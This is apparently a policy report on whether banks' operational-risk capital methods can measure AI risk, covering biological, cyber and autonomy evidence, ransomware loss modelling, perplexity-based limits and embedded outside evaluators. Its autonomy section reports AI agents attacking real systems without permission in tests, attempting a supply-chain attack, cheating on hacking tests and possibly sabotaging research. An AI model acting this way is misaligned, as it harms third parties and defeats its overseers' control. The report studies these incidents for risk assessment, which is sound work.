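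Overlap between the categories does little harm while they stay separate, because the developer can take both sets of precautions. Adding the categories together, however, could count the same $2 billion twice. Basel II's rules against double counting applied to losses that had already happened, whereas a developer has to divide up incidents that may never happen. The analysts who assess cyber risk and those who assess autonomy risk would both have good reason to include an autonomous attack.

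The Basel grid was also meant to cover every operational loss. AI frameworks cover only the dangers their writers chose to prioritise, so a total would leave out the rest. Mowshowitz worries that lists like these encourage people to treat the chosen threats as the only ones that matter. Developers can also change their thresholds. He expects a company to do so if a model crosses one in a way that looks harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. This flexibility may be sensible, but it would make totals hard to compare from one year to the next.

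The units also differ, because a bank counted only its own financial losses, while SB 53 counts deaths, injuries and property damage whoever suffers them. SB 53's definition is therefore better suited to measuring harm to society, but it leaves out some of that harm. For example, a cyberattack could stop millions of people from working for a week but destroy little property.

Some AI dangers also work by increasing others. Anthropic's policy warns that automated AI research could make all the other threats it covers develop very quickly. The February report defines sabotage largely by how much it raises the chance of a later catastrophe, and gives the example that a 50% increase in that chance would do about half as much expected harm as the catastrophe itself. Suppose, for illustration, that sabotage raises the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 3%. If the team assessing the catastrophe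 has already allowed for sabotage and reports 3%, adding the sabotage team's one percentage point would count sabotage twice and give 4% instead of 3%.

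## What evidence exists for estimating each AI risk

A bank estimated the risk in a cell from the number of past losses and the size of each. Estimating an AI risk the same way would require knowing how often harmful events happen and how much harm each one does, as well as having real outcomes to test the estimate against. There is plenty of evidence about what AI models can do and a fair amount about cyberattacks in general, but much less about how much harm AI has caused.

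### Biological risk

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence, from a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. A randomly chosen 77 could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type commonly used in gene therapies.

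Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. But with only nine successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

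The partial results were somewhat better for AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, and more people reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis, designed after the trial, estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

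This measures help with laboratory work. Turning it into a probability of mass harm requires estimating several other steps.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone decides to try | Very few known attempts |
| They get past the AI model's safeguards | The trial switched off the models' safety filters |
| They obtain materials and a laboratory | The trial supplied both |
| They succeed at separate laboratory tasks | The trial |
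| They combine the tasks and make a dangerous agent | The trial did not test this |
| They release it and people fall ill | Past attacks and natural outbreaks |

Errors accumulate along a chain like this. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five difficult steps and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by the same amount. If that multiplier is 1.42, the trial's central estimate, the chance of completing the whole chain rises almost sixfold. At 0.74 it falls by more than three-quarters, and at 2.62 it rises more than 120-fold. These results are only multiples of the risk without AI, and nobody has measured that risk.

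*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) tries to estimate some of the missing numbers. It breaks an AI model's instructions for making a weapon into steps, estimates the chance that each step works, and multiplies the chances together. It weights the result by expected casualties, based on past data on similar weapons. For frequency, it uses the number of mass murders in 2017, which was 30.

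There is little data for that last input. If one in 1,000 people prepared to commit mass murder would try to use a biological weapon (again an illustrative figure), there would be 0.03 attempts a year instead of 30, and the risk would be 1,000 times lower. Severity is nearly as uncertain. Past attacks are a poor guide to the harm from an agent that spreads from person to person, and COVID-19 is a poor guide to the harm a novice with a chatbot could cause.

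Developers' assessments don't supply these numbers either, because they compare a model with a threshold or, like Anthropic's February 2026 report, rate the risk in words. Developers use a threshold to choose safeguards, but to estimate risk they would also need to know how many people would misuse the model and how much damage those people would do.

### Cyber risk

Cyberattacks are frequent, so there is far more to count. The security firm VulnCheck tracks software flaws and looks for evidence that attackers have used them. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That equaled 1.4% of newly published flaws, down from 1.9% a year earlier. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 990, 12% more than the 884 exploited flaws that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list in 2025.

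The number of published flaws has grown much faster. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a post on an internet registry's blog, attributes the increase to AI-assisted discovery and to changes in reporting. Such an increase could mean either more risk or less, because attackers can no longer use a flaw that a defender has found and fixed.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use its models to look for software flaws. Of these findings, 126 had led to published flaws, and attackers were known to have exploited one.

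These counts are useful for deciding what to fix first, but they are not a loss distribution. A flaw is more like a bank's overdue audit finding than a loss, since it might lead to no losses or to thousands. Suppose attackers exploit 500 flaws in each of two years. In the first year, each flaw leads to $1 million of losses, totaling $500 million. In the second, 499 flaws lead to $100,000 each and one leads to $10 billion, totaling about $10.05 billion. Losses are about 20 times as high in the second year, although the count is the same.

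Many attacks also don't need a software flaw. In a survey by the security company Sophos, exploited flaws were the cause of 29% of ransomware attacks on companies with 100 to 250 employees, while stolen passwords and other credentials caused 30%. (In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files or steal data and demand payment.)

Estimates of losses from cyberattacks differ widely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, collects many of them. One security firm put the average ransom payment at $2.73 million in 2024, and another put it at about $550,000 in early 2025. Some surveys cover only each company's worst attack, which raises the average. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and attackers rarely reveal their failures. Banks had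 similar trouble until the Basel Committee defined gross loss and banks pooled their records, but there is no equally consistent set of data on losses from cyberattacks.

Even good loss data would not show how much of the harm AI caused. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the usual databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. A bank did not have this problem with its own losses, because it only had to know that it had paid. For an AI developer, the relevant loss is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its model.

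### Autonomy risk

AI systems have now acted outside their users' control in real incidents, but there is no agreed way to measure how bad those incidents were. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of models that had access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

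Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI said it knew of no real-world harm. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one that targets software other people rely on).

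Anthropic has reported incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during tests. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic assessed the severity qualitatively, based on the narrow scope of the model's actions and the fact that Claude never tried to hide them.

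Even a frequency is hard to estimate from these reports. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for such incidents and found four, or about one in 120 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. But all four occurred in tests by a single outside partner, where models that had been told they were in a simulation were then connected to the internet by mistake. The rate in tests with that mistake must have been far higher, and the rate in ordinary use could be lower or zero.

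The number of incidents also depends on the counting rule. One model attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, which could count as one incident or four. Banks count losses with a common cause as one event, and under that rule the partner's mistake might make all of the incidents a single event.

Tests of misbehaviour can give clearer frequencies. In its hacking tests, AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating, which it defines as going outside the test's scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

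A cheating rate doesn't measure how much harm the cheating does. If agents cheated on 1% of 10 million tasks (illustrative figures), those 100,000 cases might do no damage, or one of them might do a great deal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often. Hacking tests are also not a random sample of the work people give agents.

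Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, report no confirmed case of four models sabotaging research. This is evidence against frequent sabotage, but much weaker evidence against rare sabotage. For illustration, a model that sabotaged 1% of its tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 tests without sabotaging any. Anthropic (2025) argued that its models from summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of sabotage leading to a later catastrophe, but this kind of argument doesn't give a loss amount.

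Most of these incidents would be near misses under the banks' definitions, and banks left near misses out of their capital calculations. Excluding them would be a poor choice for autonomy risk, where they are most of the available evidence, but there is no established way to estimate the loss a near miss might have caused.

### A model of ransomware losses

The EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods to model risk, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which methods qualify. One option is probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear reactors and aircraft. They break an accident into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies the approach to AI, where some capabilities have no precedent. Because there is little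 failure data, it assigns risks to broad bands and has assessors record their assumptions.

The SaferAI study goes further and estimates losses in dollars. It follows a general method set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which has six steps:

1. Choose representative attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
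3. Estimate those factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose test results that indicate how capable an AI model is.
5. Ask experts how a model with those results would change each factor.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

Murray and colleagues modeled nine scenarios. In the one they describe most fully, criminal groups of about ten people break into mid-sized companies through software flaws, steal data, lock files and demand a ransom. Here are their estimates without AI.

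| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group each year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom, including victims who pay nothing | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

The low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles. The chance that an attempt succeeds comes from multiplying the chances of completing each stage, such as 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code and 65% for moving between computers. The result is 6.4%. With the total cost of an attack rounded to $0.8 million, the expected annual loss is

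10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Each input depends on further assumptions. The estimate of ten groups starts from an assumed 700 gangs and individuals who rent ransomware from its developers. About 200 of these are assumed to be groups of the right size. Of those 200, 40% are assumed to attack mid-sized companies, 40% of those attackers to both steal and lock data, and 29% of the groups that do both to get in through software flaws. Sources disagreed about the share that both steal and lock data, so the estimate uses the figure that was easiest to apply. If that share were really 80%, the number of groups and the annual loss would both double.

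The estimate of attack frequency is no more certain. The time an attack takes implies 150 attempts per group each year, past successes imply 350, and the income a group would need implies 400. The final estimate was 200, which at a 6.4% success rate means about 13 successful attacks per group each year. The records behind the 350 figure suggest about 35 successful attacks, which would raise the annual loss to roughly $280 million.

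The modellers compared their baseline with a published estimate of real ransom payments. Their ransom figure, scaled up to everyone who rents ransomware, was about $600 million a year, and the published estimate for 2024 was $813 million. This check is useful, and better than anything available for biological or autonomy risk. But it tests an average without AI and covers only ransoms, which are a small part of the modelled loss. The two totals could also be close because errors in the inputs cancel out.

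The researchers used two sets of hacking tests to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench contains 40 puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real flaws that a model must find, exploit or fix. Experts looked at the hardest task an AI model could complete and estimated each factor assuming that criminals had that model. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per scenario in each round. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they covered only the mid-sized ransomware scenario, so the researchers had an AI model play five different experts and make estimates for all nine scenarios.

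| AI that criminals have | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to complete every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

These annual losses for the ransomware scenario come from the simulated experts. The high figure in the first row is about 200 times the low one. The human experts expected AI to increase losses by much more, in some cases over ten times as much, and their answers varied more, so the range in the table probably understates how much people disagree.

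The range describes uncertainty about the average year, so this table can't provide a bank's 99.9% value-at-risk, which describes how bad a single year could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that it would be better to model the tail separately. They also advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

The tail made even the averages hard to interpret. In two of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce expected losses. One reason was that the simulated experts thought unreliable tools could get in skilled attackers' way. The other was unrelated to AI's effect on crime. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the very high values that had been raising its average.

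### How experts disagree

An earlier SaferAI pilot shows why experts' estimates differ. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts for the chance that a criminal group would create and install malware at a large company. They told the experts to assume the chance was 25% without AI, then asked them to consider AI models that could solve five increasingly hard Cybench puzzles.

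Seven experts finished, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The other five discussed the evidence in two separate groups. Here are their answers for the fourth puzzle.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but widened the average gap between the groups from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A thought a model that could solve such hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought real malware work is messier than a puzzle and few criminals know how to use AI well. Both groups accepted the test results but disagreed about what they meant, so more puzzles would not settle the disagreement. The researchers suggest directly measuring how much AI helps people, as the biology trial did.

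A bank formula that gave experts more weight for agreeing would have given each group more weight after the discussion, even though at least one group must have been wrong.

The biology trial also offers a rare chance to check AI forecasts against results. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. At the predicted rate, the AI group would have had about 21 successes instead of four. The forecasters clearly expected too much from novices using AI, although the trial was too small to rule out the 2.25-fold improvement they predicted. One trial isn't enough to show that experts generally overestimate AI risks, so it would be unwise to scale down every estimate.

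### Comparison with the banks' inputs

The table shows the closest AI equivalents of the four inputs that AMA banks used.

| Bank input | Biological | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal losses | No published losses | Reports of misuse, mostly without amounts | Incidents with little or no known loss |
| External losses | Past attacks and natural outbreaks | Ransomware surveys and payment records | Incidents at other developers and testers |
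| Scenario analysis | MOCET | SaferAI's nine models | Developers' written arguments |
| Environment and controls | The laboratory trial and capability ratings | Hacking tests and counts of flaws | Cheating rates and tests for sabotage |

Most of the recent evidence is in the bottom row. Banks used such indicators mainly to adjust estimates they already had, but biological and autonomy risk have hardly any loss estimates to adjust. A few AMA banks relied on scenarios alone, but their managers had at least worked in a business that recorded its losses. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate them.

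Among AI risks, cyber risk has the evidence closest to what banks had for operational risk. Cyber losses are frequent and measured in money, and some of the organisations that suffer them keep records. However, an AI developer could not rely on its own accounts, because the victims pay for most of the damage. It would have to use other organisations' loss records and then estimate what share of the losses its model caused.

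### How quickly the evidence becomes outdated

Basel II required five years of internal loss data, but ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. The biology trial used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. GPT-4o, a leading model in May 2024, solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles, and by late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. An estimate that depends on such a test stops being useful once models can solve nearly all the puzzles.

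Forecasts from past data have also gone wrong quickly. By July 2026, according to APNIC, published software flaws were running 46% above a forecast, and the forecasters now expected about 66,000 for the year. The cost of attacks can change quickly as well. In Sophos's surveys, the average cost of recovering from ransomware fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025.

A bank that used another bank's losses had to decide how to scale them for size. Anyone using last year's AI evidence has to adjust it for changes in capability, which is harder because it can be unclear whether the risk estimate should go up or down. A newer model might be better at hacking but less inclined to attack without permission. Defenders' tools also improve, which SaferAI's risk model doesn't account for.

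Waiting for more data would help with some of these problems and make another worse. As criminals use AI more, there will be fewer attacks without AI for comparison, so SaferAI's baseline will become harder to update. Jackson and colleagues expect that the only way to measure AI's effect may eventually be to recruit people and give AI tools to some of them. Such trials are practical for laboratory tasks and some kinds of hacking, but nobody can run one on a pandemic or a spy agency's attack.

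## What happens when the bank methods are applied to AI risks

Without such trials or any loss records, anyone who wants a total for AI risk has to start from assumed probabilities. A few invented numbers illustrate what happens when the banks' 99.9% value-at-risk is applied to those probabilities.

### A total for three AI risks

Suppose an AI model has a 10% chance over the next year of contributing to cyberattacks that do $20 billion of harm. It also has a 0.08% chance of helping with a biological attack and a 0.08% chance of escaping human control, each of which would do $2 trillion of harm. The three risks are independent, and the numbers are illustrative.

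The separate 99.9% figure for cyber is $20 billion. For the other two risks it is zero, because each has less than a 0.1% chance of happening, so the three figures add up to $20 billion. But the chance of at least one $2 trillion catastrophe is

1 − 0.9992 × 0.9992 = 0.16%

which is above 0.1%. The combined figure is therefore $2 trillion, 100 times the sum. (Value-at-risk failed to add up in the same way for a bank with two rare risks.)

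If better safeguards cut the chance of a biological catastrophe to 0.02%, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 0.09998%, just under the 0.1% threshold, and the combined figure drops to $20 billion.

| Measure (illustrative) | Biological chance 0.08% | Biological chance 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the separate 99.9% figures | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Combined 99.9% figure | $2 trillion | $20 billion |
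| Average harm in the worst 0.1% of years | About $2 trillion | About $2 trillion |
| Expected loss | $5.2 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 0.16% | 0.10% |

The combined figure falls by 99%, although the model still has about a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chance of a biological catastrophe were 0.021% instead of 0.02%, the figure would return to $2 trillion. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish 0.02% from 0.021%, or even from 0.08%.

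The combined figure depends as much on the confidence level as on the probabilities. It is $20 billion in both columns at 99.8% and $2 trillion in both at 99.95%. The 99.9% level was a convention for bank solvency, and there is no obvious reason to use the same level for pandemics.

Expected loss reflects changes in risk better than value-at-risk does. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its harm, so it falls from $5.2 billion to $4.0 billion when the safeguards improve. If each catastrophe did $200 trillion of harm instead of $2 trillion, expected loss in the second column would rise to $202 billion, while value-at-risk would stay at $20 billion.

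The choice of measure also affects which risk a developer works on. Cutting the chance of the cyber event from 10% to 1% would reduce expected loss by $1.8 billion, more than the biological safeguards did, but would leave the combined 99.9% figure unchanged. A developer trying to get under a value-at-risk limit would therefore work on the biological risk and ignore the cyber risk.

However, expected loss treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $2 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $2 billion every year. Many people would disagree, because a society can absorb the certain loss much more easily. The average harm in the worst 0.1% of years focuses on the catastrophes, but here the better safeguards barely change it, because almost all of those years still include a catastrophe. A regulator would probably want to see both expected loss and the chance of a catastrophe, which means giving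 up on a single figure.

### The price of a life inside the total

Most of the harm from a biological attack would be deaths, so the $2 trillion has to include a dollar value for each death. If each catastrophe kills 200,000 people and does little other damage, the two catastrophes contribute $3.2 billion to expected loss at $10 million a life, against $2 billion from cyber. At $2 million a life they contribute $0.64 billion, and cyber looks like the larger risk. The ranking reverses at $6.25 million a life, with no change in the probabilities or the number of deaths. All these figures are illustrative.

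Governments put monetary values on deaths, for example to decide whether a road improvement is worth its cost. They mostly base these values on how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying, and people in richer countries tend to pay more. A global total built from national values would therefore count a death in a poor country for less than a death in a rich one.

The method breaks down for the worst outcomes because the result depends almost entirely on one tiny probability that nobody can measure. If losing control of an AI system could kill all eight billion people, the harm at $10 million a life would be $80 quadrillion. Even a one-in-a-million chance a year would add $80 billion to the expected annual loss, 15 times the total in the first column.

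Banks had less trouble expressing different kinds of harm in money, because by the time an injury or a mis-sold product entered their loss data, a court or a settlement had already set the amount the bank owed.

### A modelled total for each developer

A regulator could copy the AMA by having each developer build its own risk model, get it approved and report a total. One advantage is that the developer would have to write down its assumptions. Another is that its total would fall when it improved its safeguards, whereas a measure of its size would not.

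But the regulator would have little basis for approving the model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says the science of loss-of-control risk is nascent, with no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught a model to do well on them. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also notes that companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or refute.

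A developer would therefore have more room to choose its answer than an AMA bank had. In the example, whether the developer met a $1 trillion limit on the combined figure would depend on whether it estimated the chance of the biological event at 0.08% or 0.02%. The regulator could instead impose a standard model, as Peters and colleagues wanted for banks. That would make developers' figures comparable, but the regulator would have to pick the probability.

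### Compute and revenue

The 2017 formula avoided most of these arguments by starting from a bank's volume of business. AI regulators already use similar measures of scale to decide whom to regulate. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Training compute is fairly easy to count, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But the relationship between compute and capability is weakening. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that some uses of compute add more to a model's capability than others, and that tools such as web search improve a model after training. Epoch AI still thinks compute-based rules have advantages that many alternatives lack, and suggests reviewing the measures periodically and combining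 them with tests.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, each used less than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. SB 53 may still cover these models, because it also counts compute from later fine-tuning. But a charge based on compute would have fallen for a developer that learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute.

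Revenue is the closest equivalent to gross income. Auditors check it, and it roughly tracks how many people use a developer's models. But a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. The same report describes three Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company was using internally and had not released. A developer that gives its model away could also have a large effect on risk despite earning little revenue.

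### The perplexity dispute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure closer to the models themselves, and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

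log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, and better prediction lowers the number. Developers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well.

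Pachocki argued that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression of text, which is mathematically equivalent to better prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.7, without knowing what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross the first one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for a series of such limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

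Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called pretraining loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The drawbacks are set out in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

The most important limitation of loss as a measure is that it doesn't reflect the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

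Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the limit by changing their training to make the loss worse but not the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights a related point from the reply, that developers could use the time waiting at a limit to find better training methods.

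OpenAI's own data support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason before they answer, so a regulator watching only perplexity would have seen almost none of it.

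Perplexity figures from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another's splits it into 1,600 tokens with an average loss of 0.65. Both models have a total loss of 1,040, so they predict the passage equally well, but only the second is below a limit of 0.70. Measuring loss per word on a shared set of texts would fix this.

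Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that an outside body could create such a set fairly easily, but they take gaming more seriously. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but catching subtler ones would require someone to read the training code and data, and Pachocki did not say who would do this. They also worry that developers would accumulate better algorithms while the limit was in force, and that these could leak or cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it was lifted.

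Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal because it would slow development and create a standard that people could improve. Kaplan doesn't reject it outright either, but suggests also tracking capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and had asked for "other measurements", so the two companies disagree less than the headlines suggest, and mostly about how much to rely on one number.

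Perplexity would be an even weaker measure of total risk, a use neither company has proposed. No coefficient converts perplexity into harm the way the coefficients in the 2017 formula convert business volume into money. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Two models with the same perplexity could also have very different safeguards against helping with a biological attack.

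### Separate limits, with models for review

A third design would keep a separate limit for each danger and use risk models only to inform the developer and its supervisor. Banks did something similar after the reform, when they kept AMA models for Pillar 2 assessments.

Suppose a regulator will accept a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe from the model in the example, and allows 0.05% each for biological and autonomy risk. The original model breaks both limits. After the biological safeguards improve, its combined 99.9% figure is down to $20 billion, but it still breaks the autonomy limit. With separate limits, the developer can also see which risk it still has to reduce.

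In practice the limits would have to refer to capabilities and safeguards, as current frameworks do, because nobody can test whether a probability is 0.05% or 0.08%. The model would have a more limited use, showing supervisors how much the total depends on each estimate. If a tiny change in the biological estimate moved the total by a factor of 100, a supervisor would know to examine that estimate and distrust the total. The supervisor could then ask for more tests or stronger safeguards without treating any output of the model as a pass mark.

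This design also leaves open how to weigh a safeguard that reduces biological risk but increases autonomy risk, and it doesn't limit the total risk across companies. As an illustration, if five developers each ran exactly at both 0.05% limits, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be about 0.5%, or one in 200. Noticing this would require someone to add up the risks, even if only roughly.

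### Outside assessors and bank examiners

All three designs need an outsider to check what the developer reports. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR, in October. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can publicly state whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

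OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work.

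NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but credits OpenAI for voluntarily bringing in credible assessors.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
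| Source of authority | Law | Anthropic's consent | Agreements with OpenAI |
| Access | A legal right to records and staff | Close to that of internal risk teams | Agreed projects of limited length |
| Findings about the company | Mostly confidential | Public, with narrow redactions | Public, under agreed terms |
| Power to order changes | Yes | No | No |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. The lack of authority matters most for anything resembling a capital rule, because a bank examiner who distrusts a bank's risk model can help impose a higher capital requirement, while METR can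 only publish its objections.

Publication still has some value, and METR is freer to publish than most bank examiners. Legal authority isn't sufficient either. In its review of the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Examiners' powers are also politically contested. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked US regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks.

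### Proposals for insurance and capital

Proposals to make AI developers financially responsible for harm have mostly concerned liability and insurance. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament (2020) asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems liable even when not at fault and require them to carry insurance. It proposed caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. Those amounts might be adequate for an accident with a delivery robot but are far too small for a pandemic. The European Commission later proposed AI liability rules without the insurance requirement, and eventually withdrew the proposal.

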